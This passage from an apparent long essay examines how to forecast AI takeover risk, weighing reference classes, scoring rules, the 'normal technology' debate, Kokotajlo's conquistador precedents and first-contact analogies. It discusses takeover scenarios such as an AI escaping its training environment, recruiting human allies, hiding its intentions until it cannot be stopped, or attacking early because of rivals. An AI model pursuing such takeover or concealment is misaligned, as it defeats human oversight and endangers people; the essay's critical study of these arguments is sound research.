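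Their example has two forecasters, F and G, who predict different sets of events. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know them. F reports them exactly. G does too, except that G never goes below a floor ε of 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. F is the better forecaster, but the floor affects only one event in a hundred. Under the logarithmic rule, which scores the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, G's average is worse by roughly ε². Under the Brier rule, which uses the squared gap between forecast and outcome, it is worse by roughly ε³. Luck moves an average over N events by about √(0.1/N). Distinguishing the two forecasters therefore takes around 1/ε⁴ forecasts under the logarithmic rule and 1/ε⁶ under the Brier rule, which is a hundred million and a trillion when ε is 0.01.

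This calculation is correct, but it assumes that F and G answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, luck affects both scores in nearly the same way, and about 100,000 questions would be enough. An easier test is to look only at the forecasts of 1% instead of the overall score. Suppose someone gives 1% to 300 independent events whose real chance is one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen, and by the rule of three that record is just enough to show that 1% was too high. So we can catch people who exaggerate the chance of ordinary rare events. We still can't tell whether someone who is good at forecasting rare storms and coups is also good at forecasting AI, because we lack a reference class for AI, not because of the scoring.

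Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasts of extinction by AI are too high. They argue that people who already worry about it are more likely to go into AI safety or take up forecasting, which seems right. They also blame the logarithmic scoring rule. It gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster is better off reporting the high end of their range. But a forecaster who thinks 1% and one in a million are equally likely to be correct should say 0.5%, which is near the top of the range, even if nobody scores the forecast. This is for the same reason that the arithmetic mean suited Freitas-Groff's classes.

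### Policy without a number

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using these forecasts, though not to the forecasts as an academic exercise, because a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons that they couldn't reasonably reject. A ban on releasing AI models openly, for instance, would harm everyone who benefits from open models, in order to reduce a risk that forecasters have guessed at. Officials may also not know how to interpret the guesses. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%.

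They conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development, which would probably increase the risk of extinction, and adopt policies that make sense over a wide range of risk levels, including a negligible one. One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that restrictions would raise it. The reader also asked why policies should have to be worthwhile if the risk is negligible, but not if it is high.

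A government that declines to estimate the chance of a catastrophe still makes decisions that depend on it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a safety rule would cost $100 billion and halve the chance of a catastrophe that would cost $100 trillion. The rule pays for itself if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.2%, since half of 0.2% of $100 trillion is $100 billion. A government that rejects the rule because of its cost is acting as if the chance is lower than that, even if no official writes down a probability.

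Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the sum leaves out liberty, and that whoever wants to restrict it has the burden of proof. That is a respectable political principle, and it would justify ignoring a bare guess of 3%. But it is a rule for what to do when we don't know, and following it can do serious harm if the risk turns out to be real. They are more convincing when they say that nobody knows what a given policy would do. Another reader added that we can define the risk from an asteroid by assuming that nobody tries to deflect it, whereas AI has no such baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of making them useful. A government therefore can't work out from a single probability of doom how much difference its policy would make.

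### Is AI like electricity?

A year later, Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) repeated that there is "no useful reference class" for AI risk. Yet the essay puts AI in what seems to be a reference class, general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internet. It predicts that AI will take decades to transform the economy, as those technologies did. Electricity had little effect on productivity for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners had to redesign their buildings around the production line before they saw much benefit.

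These positions are compatible as stated. Businesses have adopted many new technologies, and no technology has caused human extinction, so a forecaster can have a reference class for the speed of adoption without having one for extinction. The essay also gives no probabilities and presents its slow, manageable future as the median outcome, which is consistent with a one-in-ten chance of something far worse.

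But the essay also draws conclusions about risk. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and their argument is appealing partly because people have kept control of earlier technologies. If AI is similar enough to those technologies for their history to be evidence about control, then past inventions are a reference class for AI risk after all, as Freitas-Groff assumed. Otherwise, the history of electricity gives us no reason to expect that AI will stay under control, and the argument has to rest on how AI systems work. Narayanan and Kapoor do offer arguments about how AI systems work, but then they are reasoning from mechanisms, as the people they disagree with do.

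### Reference class tennis

Critics disagree even about what to compare AI's speed of adoption with, and each side has picked a comparison that gives the answer it already expected. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay compares generative AI with the personal computer. About 40% of American adults used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, compared with 20% within three years for the PC, but the essay discounts this difference because people used AI for only 0.5% to 3.5% of their working hours and because PCs cost far more. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply posted on LessWrong, instead compares AI with social media, search engines and smartphones, which spread in years rather than decades. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) objects that Narayanan and Kapoor look at cautious adopters, such as hospitals buying software to detect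 sepsis. It focuses instead on the boldest adopters, above all the AI companies themselves, and on the 76% of doctors in one study who were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, calls this "reference class tennis". In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010) he describes a three-way match over whether AI would begin to improve itself and transform the world:

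| Player | Reference class | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A LessWrong user called taw | Beliefs that a new world is coming, which have supposedly never come true | Nothing much happens |
| The economist Robin Hanson | Jumps to a faster mode of growth: animal brains, humans, farming, industry | The world economy starts doubling every week or two |
| Yudkowsky, if he had to play | The origin of life, and the change from evolution to human design | Anyone who extrapolates from the past looks far too cautious |

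Whatever happens with advanced AI, someone will be able to say afterwards that it resembled their reference class and not the others. Yudkowsky suspects that people usually start with a conclusion and then look for a class that supports it.

Yudkowsky accepts that base rates work for some things. If a student planned to finish each of the last three assignments more than a week early but finished each a day or two before the deadline, we should predict the same for the next one, even if the student says this time will be different. Base rates work here because the past cases resemble the new one as closely as they resemble each other. Self-improving AI differs from farming far more than one homework assignment differs from another. By this test, most of the classes in the previous section are analogies rather than reference classes, and so is his own.

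Hanson and Yudkowsky had already argued about this on a mailing list five years earlier. Yudkowsky (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, claimed that there is no outside view of when AI will arrive, because nothing in the past is similar enough. Hanson (2005), replying under the same title, proposed a reference class of events that somebody had predicted while insisting that nothing else was like them. We could count how many of those events happened and how long they took. Yudkowsky objected that Hanson must have had a good idea of what he would find when he chose that class, and asked why he didn't use predictions by people whose names end in N. Hanson answered that the inside view is so often bad that even a crude outside view is usually a big improvement.

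Hanson's class is clever, but nobody in the exchange had collected the data. It would also be hard to compile a fair list of such predictions, since we remember the people who were spectacularly wrong and tend to forget that anyone doubted the ones who were right. Hanson made a more useful suggestion in his replies to Yudkowsky's 2010 post. He said that the inside view also relies on abstractions, such as "intelligence" and "self-improving", and that we should ask how accurate past predictions based on those abstractions have been.

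### Many methods under one name

Daniel Kokotajlo, who now works at the AI Futures Project, proposed in 2021 that people stop using the phrase "outside view". It originally meant forecasting from a reference class, but he had heard people use it for extrapolating a trend, averaging several models, deferring to experts, adjusting for a suspected bias, and dismissing an idea because it sounded like science fiction. He had also heard people describe one well-known model of when advanced AI would arrive as both an outside view and an inside view.

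He objected that people trust all these methods because of the reputation of one. The studies that made the outside view respectable tested forecasts from reference classes. They don't show that we should lower an estimate because a claim sounds weird, or that shifting a forecast by a gut-feeling amount to correct for bias brings it closer to the truth. He liked reference classes and thought most of the other methods had their uses, but he wanted people to say which one they were using so that others could ask how good it was.

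One reader replied that people usually make this clear already, and that most of the methods on the list are statistical in a broad sense. The reader added that participants in Tetlock's forecasting tournaments also had dozens of classes to choose from and no rule for choosing, yet the good ones did well. That is a fair answer to the claim that reference class tennis makes base rates useless everywhere. It is weaker for AI takeover, because the tournament forecasters learned from their results and there are no results yet for AI takeover forecasts.

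### The record of reasoning from mechanisms

Yudkowsky's alternative is to reason about causes and accept that the resulting predictions will be "weak" and "vague". For example, he predicts that some AI will eventually improve itself rapidly, without saying when. This method had mixed results in the nuclear tests that de Neufville describes. Physicists correctly predicted that the first bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, but they were wrong about the yield at Castle Bravo. They relied on some of the best-tested theory in science, and nobody has a comparable theory of how advanced AI will behave.

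Arguments about the mechanisms of AI have often gone wrong when nobody could check them. The reader who replied to Kokotajlo recalled a popular argument that AI had recently become about as intelligent as an insect, just as computers matched the power of an insect's brain, so human-level AI should arrive with human-level computing power. But the roboticist Hans Moravec had made the insect comparison around 1990, and in 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom had dated the same milestone to the 1970s. The argument would have been less persuasive to people who knew how many earlier machines it had fitted.

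Sceptics of AI have made similar mistakes. In 1978 the chess master David Levy won a bet that no computer would beat him within ten years. *AI is Not Normal Technology* recounts that in 1996 he predicted Garry Kasparov would beat IBM's Deep Blue by six games to nil. Kasparov won four to two and lost the rematch a year later. Kasparov then argued for years that a human and a computer together would beat any computer alone, which stopped being true around 2013.

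*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a review of the book Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares, now makes the same complaint about Yudkowsky himself. It argues that the book relies on parables and analogies instead of a theory that data could refute. We learn less when a vague prediction comes true than when a precise one does, because a vague prediction is harder to get wrong.

### When "this time is different" can be tested

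An anonymous essay, *But AI is Different*, argues that this problem affects most arguments for AI risk. When someone points out that people have controlled unwilling populations for thousands of years, the reply is that superintelligent AI would be far more capable than any human population. When someone points out that progress in AI depends on building more computing hardware, the reply is that a clever enough system would find a way around that. Any base rate can be dismissed by imagining a system extreme enough to break it. According to the essay, this explains why well-informed people who agree on the facts can put the risk at 1% or at 50%, since no fact could change either side's mind.

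The essay also claims that arguments of this kind have a poor forecasting record, but it supports this with an anecdote when it needs a count of how often they were right. Before 1917, Russian revolutionaries argued at length about the working class and Russia's uniqueness, and none foresaw what would matter for economic development. The essay adds that historians still disagree about what ended slavery, and that prediction should be harder than explaining the past.

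The best reply is a comment under the essay from an account that describes itself as an autonomous AI agent. If we can't predict an unprecedented system from first principles, we also can't be confident that it belongs with slave populations or past technology panics. That leaves wide uncertainty, which is a reason for caution when one possible outcome is extinction. A human reader made the narrower point that electricity and television were never likely to automate all mental work, while AI has a much clearer way of doing it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* adds that if we always expect continuity because earlier predictions of upheaval failed, we can never predict a change larger than the largest so far.

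The essay is right about one way of arguing, but wrong to treat every claimed difference as an example of it. For instance, Steinhardt's observation that AI systems can copy themselves is about existing systems, so anyone can check it. Supporters of a claim that this time is different can make it testable by naming the feature that breaks the old pattern and predicting something that people relying on that pattern would consider unlikely and that we should see before any catastrophe. They should also say what result would make them less confident.

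Both sides of the dispute over whether AI is a normal technology have made some predictions like this. The AI Futures Project predicted in 2025 that AI would begin a cycle of rapid self-improvement within two to ten years, so it will be wrong if no such cycle has begun by the end of 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor say they have tried to make predictions that could show whether AI is behaving like a normal technology. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, some of their predictions about forecasting and persuasion have already proved false or soon will.

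Those predictions concern how fast AI improves and what it can do, but AI could become extremely capable while people remain in control of it. To test the fear of takeover more directly, someone could predict that more capable models will more often act against their instructions in ways that training fails to correct. Developers can measure this from one model to the next, and a long series of more capable models with no such increase should reassure anyone who predicted one. But some people expect the trouble to start only when a system is clever enough to hide its intentions until it can't be stopped. They may be right, but good behaviour by today's models can't count against their view, and they need other evidence to persuade anyone who doesn't already agree.

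## The case that colonial conquest is a precedent for AI takeover

Daniel Kokotajlo's much-cited *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020) argues that AI takeover has a historical precedent. It describes three small groups of Iberians who gained control of large, rich regions in the early 1500s. Kokotajlo used these cases as counterexamples to the belief that nobody can take over the world without first having more power than the rest of it combined. He did not use them to calculate a base rate.

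Other writers have used the same conquests to argue that people facing a much more capable AI couldn't foresee how it would beat them. Some readers also infer from the conquests that an AI takeover is likely, which is a much stronger claim.

### More power than everyone else combined

In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a short talk from June 2020, Kokotajlo objects to the argument that an AI would need something like god-like intelligence or technology to take over the world. The reasoning is that a dangerous AI would probably appear in a laboratory with little money and no army, so it would have to be stronger than the whole world to win. He later called one version of this "The China Argument". In this version, China is far more capable than any single person but still can't take over the world, so an AI only somewhat more capable than the cleverest person would have no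 chance.

In a later review, posted under the LessWrong copy of *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Kokotajlo wrote that people he respected, including some at Open Philanthropy, seemed to think this way. He cited a report by Joe Carlsmith as an example of what was at stake. The report considered a case in which AI with its own aims has escaped, is seeking power and has already done at least a trillion dollars' worth of damage. Carlsmith put the chance that it would then take over the world at 40%, which Kokotajlo thought was low.

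A counterexample can change an estimate like Carlsmith's without supplying a base rate. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a takeover requires more power than the rest of the world combined. They give an escaped AI a 10% chance of success if that is true and 60% if it is false, so their overall estimate is 35%. If the conquests persuade them that there is no such requirement, their estimate rises to 60%. Someone who already thought there was no such requirement has no reason to change their estimate.

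### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Hernán Cortés landed in Yucatán in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, intending to conquer the Aztec Empire, which had several million people. He destroyed his ships so that his men couldn't retreat. On the way to the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, he fought some local peoples and allied with others who resented Aztec rule. Tenochtitlan was an island city of more than 200,000 people. The emperor, Moctezuma, received him warily. Cortés took him hostage and governed through him.

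The expedition was illegal, and a Spanish force twice the size of Cortés's soon landed to arrest him. He left 200 men in the capital, defeated the new force in a surprise attack and recruited the survivors. When he returned, the city was already turning against the Spaniards, who fought their way out at night with heavy losses. Moctezuma died during the fighting. Kokotajlo writes that the Spaniards murdered him, though Spanish chroniclers blamed his own subjects.

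Cortés took refuge in Tlaxcala, a city already considering rebellion, and started a general uprising while smallpox killed people on all sides. In May 1521 he began the final assault on Tenochtitlan with about 1,000 Spaniards, 16 cannons and 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztecs. After he won, the Spaniards broke their treaties with the allies who had made up nearly all of his army.

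Francisco Pizarro had 168 soldiers when he entered Inca territory in 1532. The Inca empire was much bigger than the Aztec one, but it was suffering from an epidemic and a civil war, in which the emperor Atahualpa had just defeated his brother. Pizarro said he came in peace, then ambushed Atahualpa at their meeting and took him hostage. He gave orders through Atahualpa for months before killing him. He then allied with some of the Inca generals and took the capital, Cuzco, where he ruled through puppet emperors. One of them, Manco Inca, escaped and led a rebellion that wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but failed to retake the city. The Spaniards later fought one another and didn't control the whole region until 1572, so Kokotajlo's claim that small forces can conquer "quickly" is true of Cuzco but less true of the region as a whole.

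His third case is the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque. In 1506, eight years after the first Portuguese ships reached the Indian Ocean, Albuquerque helped his king plan to seize its most important ports and control the trade between regions far richer than Portugal. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and in several battles his enemies had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo reckons that he had completed the plan by 1513, without help from an epidemic or a civil war. However, he got more support from home than the Spaniards did, and he wanted to hold ports rather than rule the empires behind them.

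### Technology and cunning

An obvious objection is that Kokotajlo picked three of the luckiest of history's many successful conquerors. He replies that luck is a poor explanation when three men from the same small region conquered three empires in the same period. He also says that he had never heard of Afonso on the morning he began writing. He reasoned that if Cortés and Pizarro had succeeded for a common reason, something similar should have happened elsewhere at about that time, and he found Afonso after about twenty minutes of searching. This was a small successful prediction, but he was searching for successes, so he was unlikely to find failed expeditions. Kokotajlo also acknowledges that Afonso took ports rather than an empire.

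Kokotajlo thinks technology was part of the explanation. Steel armour, horses and gunpowder were new to the Aztecs and Incas, but armoured men could still die. Guns were slow to reload, so the Spaniards mostly fought with swords. An audience member at his talk suggested that armour Aztec weapons couldn't pierce was in a sense a god-like power. Kokotajlo answered that many Spaniards had swapped theirs for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. The Aztecs had also come close to wiping out the Spaniards several times.

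He asks us to imagine that Cortés had given all his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them to use it and gone home. He doubts they would have conquered Mexico, even though they would have known the country far better than Cortés did.

He suggests they would have lacked strategic and diplomatic cunning. The conquistadors seemed to know which promises they could break and which outrages people would tolerate, whereas local rulers often misjudged the Spanish badly. He attributes this to experience. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, Pizarro could learn from Cortés, and the Portuguese had spent about a century building forts and taking ports around Africa.

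Kokotajlo calls this explanation a "non-expert guess", although much of his argument depends on it. He soon set out to check it by reading histories, and first recorded his predictions in *Predictions questions about conquistadors* (May 2020). He gave only a 65% chance that he would conclude the Aztecs had been at a disadvantage in diplomatic cunning, and an 80% chance that he would conclude they had understood Spanish weapons and tactics less well than the Spaniards understood Aztec ones.

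### Four lessons for AI

The conquerors began with a very small share of the region's power. Kokotajlo says that Cortés landed with about a thousandth as many troops as Tenochtitlan had. His own figures for the Aztec army in 1521 imply a ratio between 1 in 160 and 1 in 600, which is still tiny. Cortés made up the difference largely by persuading some local people to fight others. Kokotajlo therefore suggests picturing a war between humans and other humans who have AI advisers, rather than between humans and robots. In this scenario, the side with the advisers wins, and by the end the advisers are in charge, using the people who obey them to put down the people who don't.

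The conquerors' advantage was also modest, so an AI might not need self-replicating nanobots or the ability to persuade anyone of anything. Better software for flying drones, aiming missile defences, breaking into computers and writing propaganda might be enough. In his talk, Kokotajlo gave the example of a rifle that fires itself when the bullet will hit. In a world full of AI systems that people mostly control, the dangerous one might only have to be somewhat better than the rest. Kokotajlo adds that if he is wrong about cunning, this lesson becomes stronger, because the conquistadors then won with an even smaller advantage. That doesn't follow if something else, such as epidemics or local politics, explains their success in place of cunning, because the conquests would then be weaker evidence of what a modest advantage can achieve.

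Cortés also knew very little about Mexico when he set out. He had heard rumours of a rich empire, and two years later he ruled it. Kokotajlo imagines an AI that realizes it is in a training environment and hacks its way out, knowing only a few general facts about the people who made it. Today's language models know much more, because they are trained on an enormous amount of human writing.

Finally, the conquerors fought among themselves. Cortés had to defeat an army sent to arrest him, Pizarro's men fought a civil war, and Afonso captured Malacca against the orders of a Portuguese rival. Kokotajlo expects that AI systems could likewise take over while competing fiercely with each other. He asks why no local ruler played the Spaniards off against each other, and answers that the reason was partly cunning but "mostly other things". He doesn't say what those were, except that the conquistadors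 were presumably united in the ways that mattered. Since he infers this unity from their victory, we can't use it to predict whether competing AI systems would be united enough to take over.

### One victory at a time

In his talk, Kokotajlo modelled how a conqueror gains power instead of simply comparing the strength of each side. He described military takeover as a diplomatic process in which a conqueror convinces people to obey him by defeating rivals and offering a better "Schelling point" than they do. A Schelling point is a choice people converge on because each expects the others to make it. A town that expects its neighbours to side with Cortés has a reason to join him too, and its joining gives the next town a stronger reason. Each victory brings allies for the next battle, and some rivals change sides without a fight.

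Under this model, a conqueror can start with a very small army. If each victory doubled his army, 500 men would become 128,000 after eight victories, and he would never have to fight everyone at once. Cortés's army did grow enormously in two years. Kokotajlo says that 98% of it was local allies, and that Cortés led local armies against neighbouring states immediately after the Aztecs fell.

At the final siege, Cortés's side may have been as large as the Aztec army, which could be evidence that a conqueror needs more power than everyone else. But he gained almost all of this support after he landed, and anyone who counted his men in 1519 would have dismissed him. A conqueror may well need overwhelming power by the end without having any of it at the start.

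Kokotajlo was trying to work out how large the conquistadors' advantage was. From a list of their equipment, he would have guessed that they could beat a force ten times their size, yet they defeated empires about 10,000 times bigger. A reader replied that we can't infer the size of an advantage from the size of the empire it wins. If each conquest makes the next one easier, anyone whose advantage passes a certain threshold can keep going until there is little left to conquer. Similarly, the richest people in the world aren't a million times cleverer or harder-working than average. Kokotajlo agreed and dropped his comparison.

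Another reader asked why, if conquest makes further conquest easier, nobody has conquered the whole world. Large premodern empires seem to have stopped growing at around 60 million people. The Mongol Empire reached about 110 million, then split within a generation. One reply was that bigger empires are harder to hold together, because messages take longer to arrive and the rulers have less in common with their subjects. Those limits might matter much less to copies of one AI system that can communicate instantly, but we can't test that against past empires.

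The model also makes weapons less important than they first seem. Kokotajlo said that he expected a real AI takeover to be mostly non-military.

### The caveat about disease

Several readers, including Matthew Barnett, who later co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, objected that Kokotajlo had neglected the diseases that Europeans brought to the Americas. Kokotajlo answered that disease hadn't helped Afonso, and that it could have reduced the Aztecs' and Incas' strength by 90% at most. Defeating an enemy 10,000 times your size would then be like defeating one 1,000 times your size, which is still remarkable. Barnett thought that a society that has lost 90% of its people can hardly function, so its strength falls by far more than 90%.

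Kokotajlo at first qualified his claim that a small force can occasionally conquer large parts of the world, adding the words "In times of chaos & disruption, at least." With that caveat, the conquests are a precedent for AI takeover only in a world already in crisis. After reading what he called "three giant history books", he withdrew the caveat and said his original claims were correct.

He went further in his later review, under *Precedents for Takeover*, saying that he still endorsed the post, that it had held up very well and that the criticism about disease was "pretty wrong". Neither the withdrawal nor the review names the three books. The review links to follow-up posts and a comment thread, but anyone who reads only the original post has to take his word for it.

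### Weapons that nobody has imagined

Yudkowsky and Soares use the Aztecs differently in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *The end is nigh*, a hostile review in the Spectator, Ball (2025) describes a passage in which the Aztecs confidently await the Spanish invaders, unaware that guns exist. Ball says Yudkowsky and Soares use it to explain that AI might have more advanced ways of killing us than we currently understand.

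The passage is a reply to people who won't worry about AI until somebody tells them exactly how it would win. An Aztec who asked in 1518 exactly how the Spaniards would win wouldn't have got a correct answer from anybody, and he would have been wrong to feel reassured by that. Yudkowsky and Soares take up related doubts in a chapter called "We'd Lose". The questions it answers, listed in *Resources for Chapter 6* on their book's website, include how an AI stuck inside a computer could threaten anyone.

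This argument requires only that people can lose to something they hadn't thought of. It doesn't depend on guns having decided the war, and Kokotajlo thinks they did little of the killing. By the final siege, the Aztecs had seen Spanish guns in use and had driven the Spaniards out of their capital once, but they still lost, so surprise was not their only problem. People might likewise lose to an AI even if they worked out in advance how it would attack.

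The most damaging surprise could be a tactic rather than a weapon. One reader of Kokotajlo's talk, drawing on Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel*, suggested that the Incas had no experience of an enemy who would invite an emperor to talks and kidnap him. Another replied that the Incas understood deception well, and that European kings walked into ambushes too.

*Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts*, a post prompted by a novel about the Aztecs, considers the position of Moctezuma and his advisers, who had to decide what to do about strange soldiers entering their lands with unfamiliar animals and technology. The post treats this as a possible parallel with AI but warns of "many important disanalogies".

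### Attacking before it is safe to

*Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors*, a LessWrong post, draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same history. Cortés couldn't wait until victory was certain, because other Spaniards would have stopped him or gone in his place. An AI with rivals might be in the same position. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an AI has a 30% chance of taking over today and would have a 90% chance in a year, but a competitor or its own developers have an 80% chance of stopping it before then. If it waits, its chance is 0.2 × 0.9, or 18%, so it does better to attack now, even though it will probably lose.

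An AI that attacks this early would also need human allies, as Cortés did, and people might defeat it. A system with enough rivals may be unable to wait until nobody can stop it, which matters for the fear that dangerous systems will behave well until then. The argument depends on substantial assumptions, which the post lists: there must be several would-be conquerors, and none of them can be far ahead of the others.

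### From possible to likely

The three claims that people draw from the conquests need different kinds of evidence.

| Claim | Who uses the conquests to argue for it | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| A small force with a modest advantage can take over | Kokotajlo | One genuine case |
| The weaker side can't foresee how it will lose | Yudkowsky and Soares | Cases of decisive surprise, and reasons to expect a similar gap between AI and people |
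| An AI takeover is likely | Lobo comes closest | A count of attempts, including failures, and reasons to think that AI would make one |

Kokotajlo claims only that takeover by a small AI "isn't as implausible" as people sometimes think, and he says his cases don't "prove anything about AI". Similarly, the discussion under *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, a LessWrong post about how AI might disempower humanity, includes the remark that the conquistadors did nothing "magical". It also distinguishes forecasting from "exploratory engineering", which means working out whether something could be done at all, often under assumptions that almost nobody expects to hold. Kokotajlo's argument is closer to exploratory engineering than to forecasting.

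*Precedents for the Unprecedented* is similarly cautious about Australia, where British settlers seized land and treated Aboriginal values and institutions as negligible. It says that a superintelligent AI "could" come to treat humanity the same way, gradually taking control of important resources and institutions.

Yudkowsky and Soares think disaster is likely, but for other reasons. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, on their book's website, says it is "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone if people rush to build systems smarter than themselves, because the AI would consume the Earth's resources to pursue some goal of its own. It adds that the book's title isn't meant to express complete certainty. Ball complains that the book never explains why safeguards would inevitably fail or why AI would necessarily kill us. The Aztec passage couldn't answer his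 complaint, because it is about how an attack might work, not whether one would happen.

The comparison can grow stronger as people repeat it. In a 2024 book, Henry Kissinger, Craig Mundie and Eric Schmidt wrote that AI is arriving "like the conquistadors, triggering whispers both of excitement and of mistrust". That sentence describes how people react to a powerful newcomer and doesn't predict who will win. Francisco Lobo's *The Silicon Conquistadors* quotes it to support the idea that AI's approach leaves us as vulnerable as the Aztecs or the Māori were just before their first contact with Europeans. Lobo adds that humans are "potentially about to become a subjugated species". The word "potentially" keeps this short of a forecast, but a reader could easily miss it.

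Cortés and Pizarro set out to conquer, so their conquests can provide some evidence about whether an AI that tried to take over would succeed, but none about whether it would try. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an AI escaping and seeking power. If someone raises their estimate of its chance of success from 35% to 60% because of the conquests, as in the earlier example, their estimate of the risk of takeover goes from 3.5% to 6%. Even if they were certain that such an AI would succeed, the risk would be only 10%, so they would need some other argument to go higher than that.

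## The case that encounters between societies are a poor guide

People were comparing the conquest of the Americas with the arrival of a superior alien intelligence long before Kokotajlo compared it with the arrival of advanced AI. In 1961 a study for NASA warned that many societies sure of their place in the universe had disintegrated after meeting unfamiliar societies with other ideas and ways of life. Astronomers, anthropologists and historians have argued since then about how much we can learn from such cases. They had no data about aliens, so they were arguing about what we can infer from human history about an encounter with no precedent.

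### Columbus, the Renaissance and Commodore Perry

The physicist Stephen Hawking made the best-known version of the comparison. In a 2010 documentary, he said that if aliens visited us, the outcome would be much like Columbus's landing in America, which "didn't turn out well for the Native Americans" (Heussner, 2010). He suggested that aliens advanced enough to reach Earth might be nomads looking for planets to conquer and colonize. Six years later, he said more cautiously that meeting an advanced civilization "could be like" Native Americans meeting Columbus (National Geographic, 2018).

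The astronomer Frank Drake, who in 1960 carried out what is usually considered the first search for alien civilizations, expected aliens to send us vast libraries of useful information (quoted in Charbonneau 2024, *SETI, artificial intelligence, and existential projection*). He compared the effect to the Renaissance, when rediscovered ancient texts gave Europe new ideas. Hawking and Drake each drew on a real historical episode, yet they made nearly opposite forecasts. They differed partly because Hawking imagined a visit and Drake imagined a radio message, and a civilization a hundred light years away can send knowledge more easily than it can seize land.

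Michael Michaud, a retired American diplomat who chaired working groups on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), suggests a third episode, Commodore Matthew Perry's arrival in Japan in 1853. He uses it for the case in which the aliens we meet might be only a century ahead of us. Perry had four ships and orders to open Japanese ports to American trade. When Japanese officials told him to leave, he threatened to destroy them if they fought, fired blank shots from his 73 cannons and sent a ship closer to the capital. He came back in 1854 with ten ships and 1,600 men, and the two sides agreed to a treaty after a month of negotiations. Michaud concludes that societies with unequal technology can meet without armed conflict.

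Some of his readers disagreed. One said that Japan had been in contact with Europeans since the 1500s and had an office for studying them, so this was hardly a first contact. Another said that sailing a fleet into a country's waters and threatening war is itself violence. The episode also won't reassure someone who worries about AI taking control. Japan kept its independence, but it gave the stronger side what it had come for, and AI might likewise take control without a fight.

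### Objections from anthropology and history

In *Ten Thousand Revolutions* (2006), the anthropologist Kathryn Denning observes that SETI scientists often use a single cultural analogy where anthropologists would compare many cultures. The archaeologist Bruce Trigger, for instance, compared seven early civilizations and found both important regularities and important differences. We can't tell which parts of Columbus's story were typical without comparing it with other cases.

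Denning also thinks that we absorb simplified stories about how civilizations develop and apply them to other worlds without noticing. In 1698, for example, the Dutch astronomer Christiaan Huygens took dark spots on Jupiter for clouds of water and inferred rain, then plants, then animals, and finally reasoning creatures with houses, farms, wars and astronomers. He admitted that his argument would fail if any of his claims about the planets were wrong. He didn't worry about his claims about culture, because he assumed that God would arrange life elsewhere much as on Earth.

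A modern example is Guillermo Lemarchand's estimate of how long civilizations last once they can communicate between the stars. He used trends in population growth, war and the spread of democracy on Earth to put the lower limit at about 150 to 200 years. Denning calls the work fascinating, but says that most social scientists wouldn't use one planet's history to estimate a figure for all the others. She objects that a curve drawn through past events doesn't show what caused them. Without knowing the causes, we can't tell whether the pattern will continue on Earth, let alone whether it applies to another species. Anthropologists will usually say only that one thing could lead to another if many conditions are met, and list those conditions.

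She considers bold conjectures legitimate in SETI research because a successful search would test them. A wrong guess about aliens also does little harm while nobody has met any. Bold conjectures about AI takeover are riskier, because only a takeover would decisively show that a reassuring one was wrong.

Steven Dick, a former chief historian of NASA, is friendlier to analogies, although he too insists that we can't use them to predict the future. He points out that astrobiologists study microbes in places like Antarctic lakes as stand-ins for life on other worlds, and that their field could hardly exist without such comparisons. He thinks a historical analogy can help us see what to look out for, as long as it is neither so general that it means nothing nor so specific that it misleads. He cites Denning's later chapter, *Impossible Predictions of the Unprecedented* (2013), for the warning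 that people easily get carried away and compare details that don't matter. By this standard, we might learn from the conquest of Mexico to watch for a newcomer who recruits local allies, but we couldn't use the two years that Cortés needed to estimate how long an AI would take.

Charbonneau distrusts these forecasts for a different reason. She argues that people who imagine aliens project the worries of their own time onto them. During the Cold War, SETI scientists wondered whether civilizations destroy themselves soon after inventing radio. At a US–Soviet conference in 1971, an American astronomer proposed exploding both countries' nuclear arsenals in space as a signal to other worlds. More recently, researchers have planned to look for industrial pollution in the atmospheres of distant planets, and many now expect any aliens we find to be AI.

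This is a good reason not to treat the popularity of a forecast as evidence for it. If many people think of Columbus because colonialism is already on their minds, their agreement adds little. But a forecast can reflect the worries of its time and still be right, and Cold War scientists had good reason to fear nuclear war. Charbonneau's argument also fits less well with one case she mentions, that of the Soviet astronomer Iosif Shklovsky. He warned in 1965, long before AI was a common public worry, that creating artificial intelligent beings might be fatal to a civilization.

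### What makes an analogy a good argument

Denning's demand for causes also appears in the philosophy of analogy. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), Paul Bartha describes the basic form of an argument from analogy. A familiar case (the source) resembles a less familiar one (the target) in some known respects. The source has a further feature, so the target plausibly has it too. The known similarities are called the positive analogy, and the known differences are called the negative analogy.

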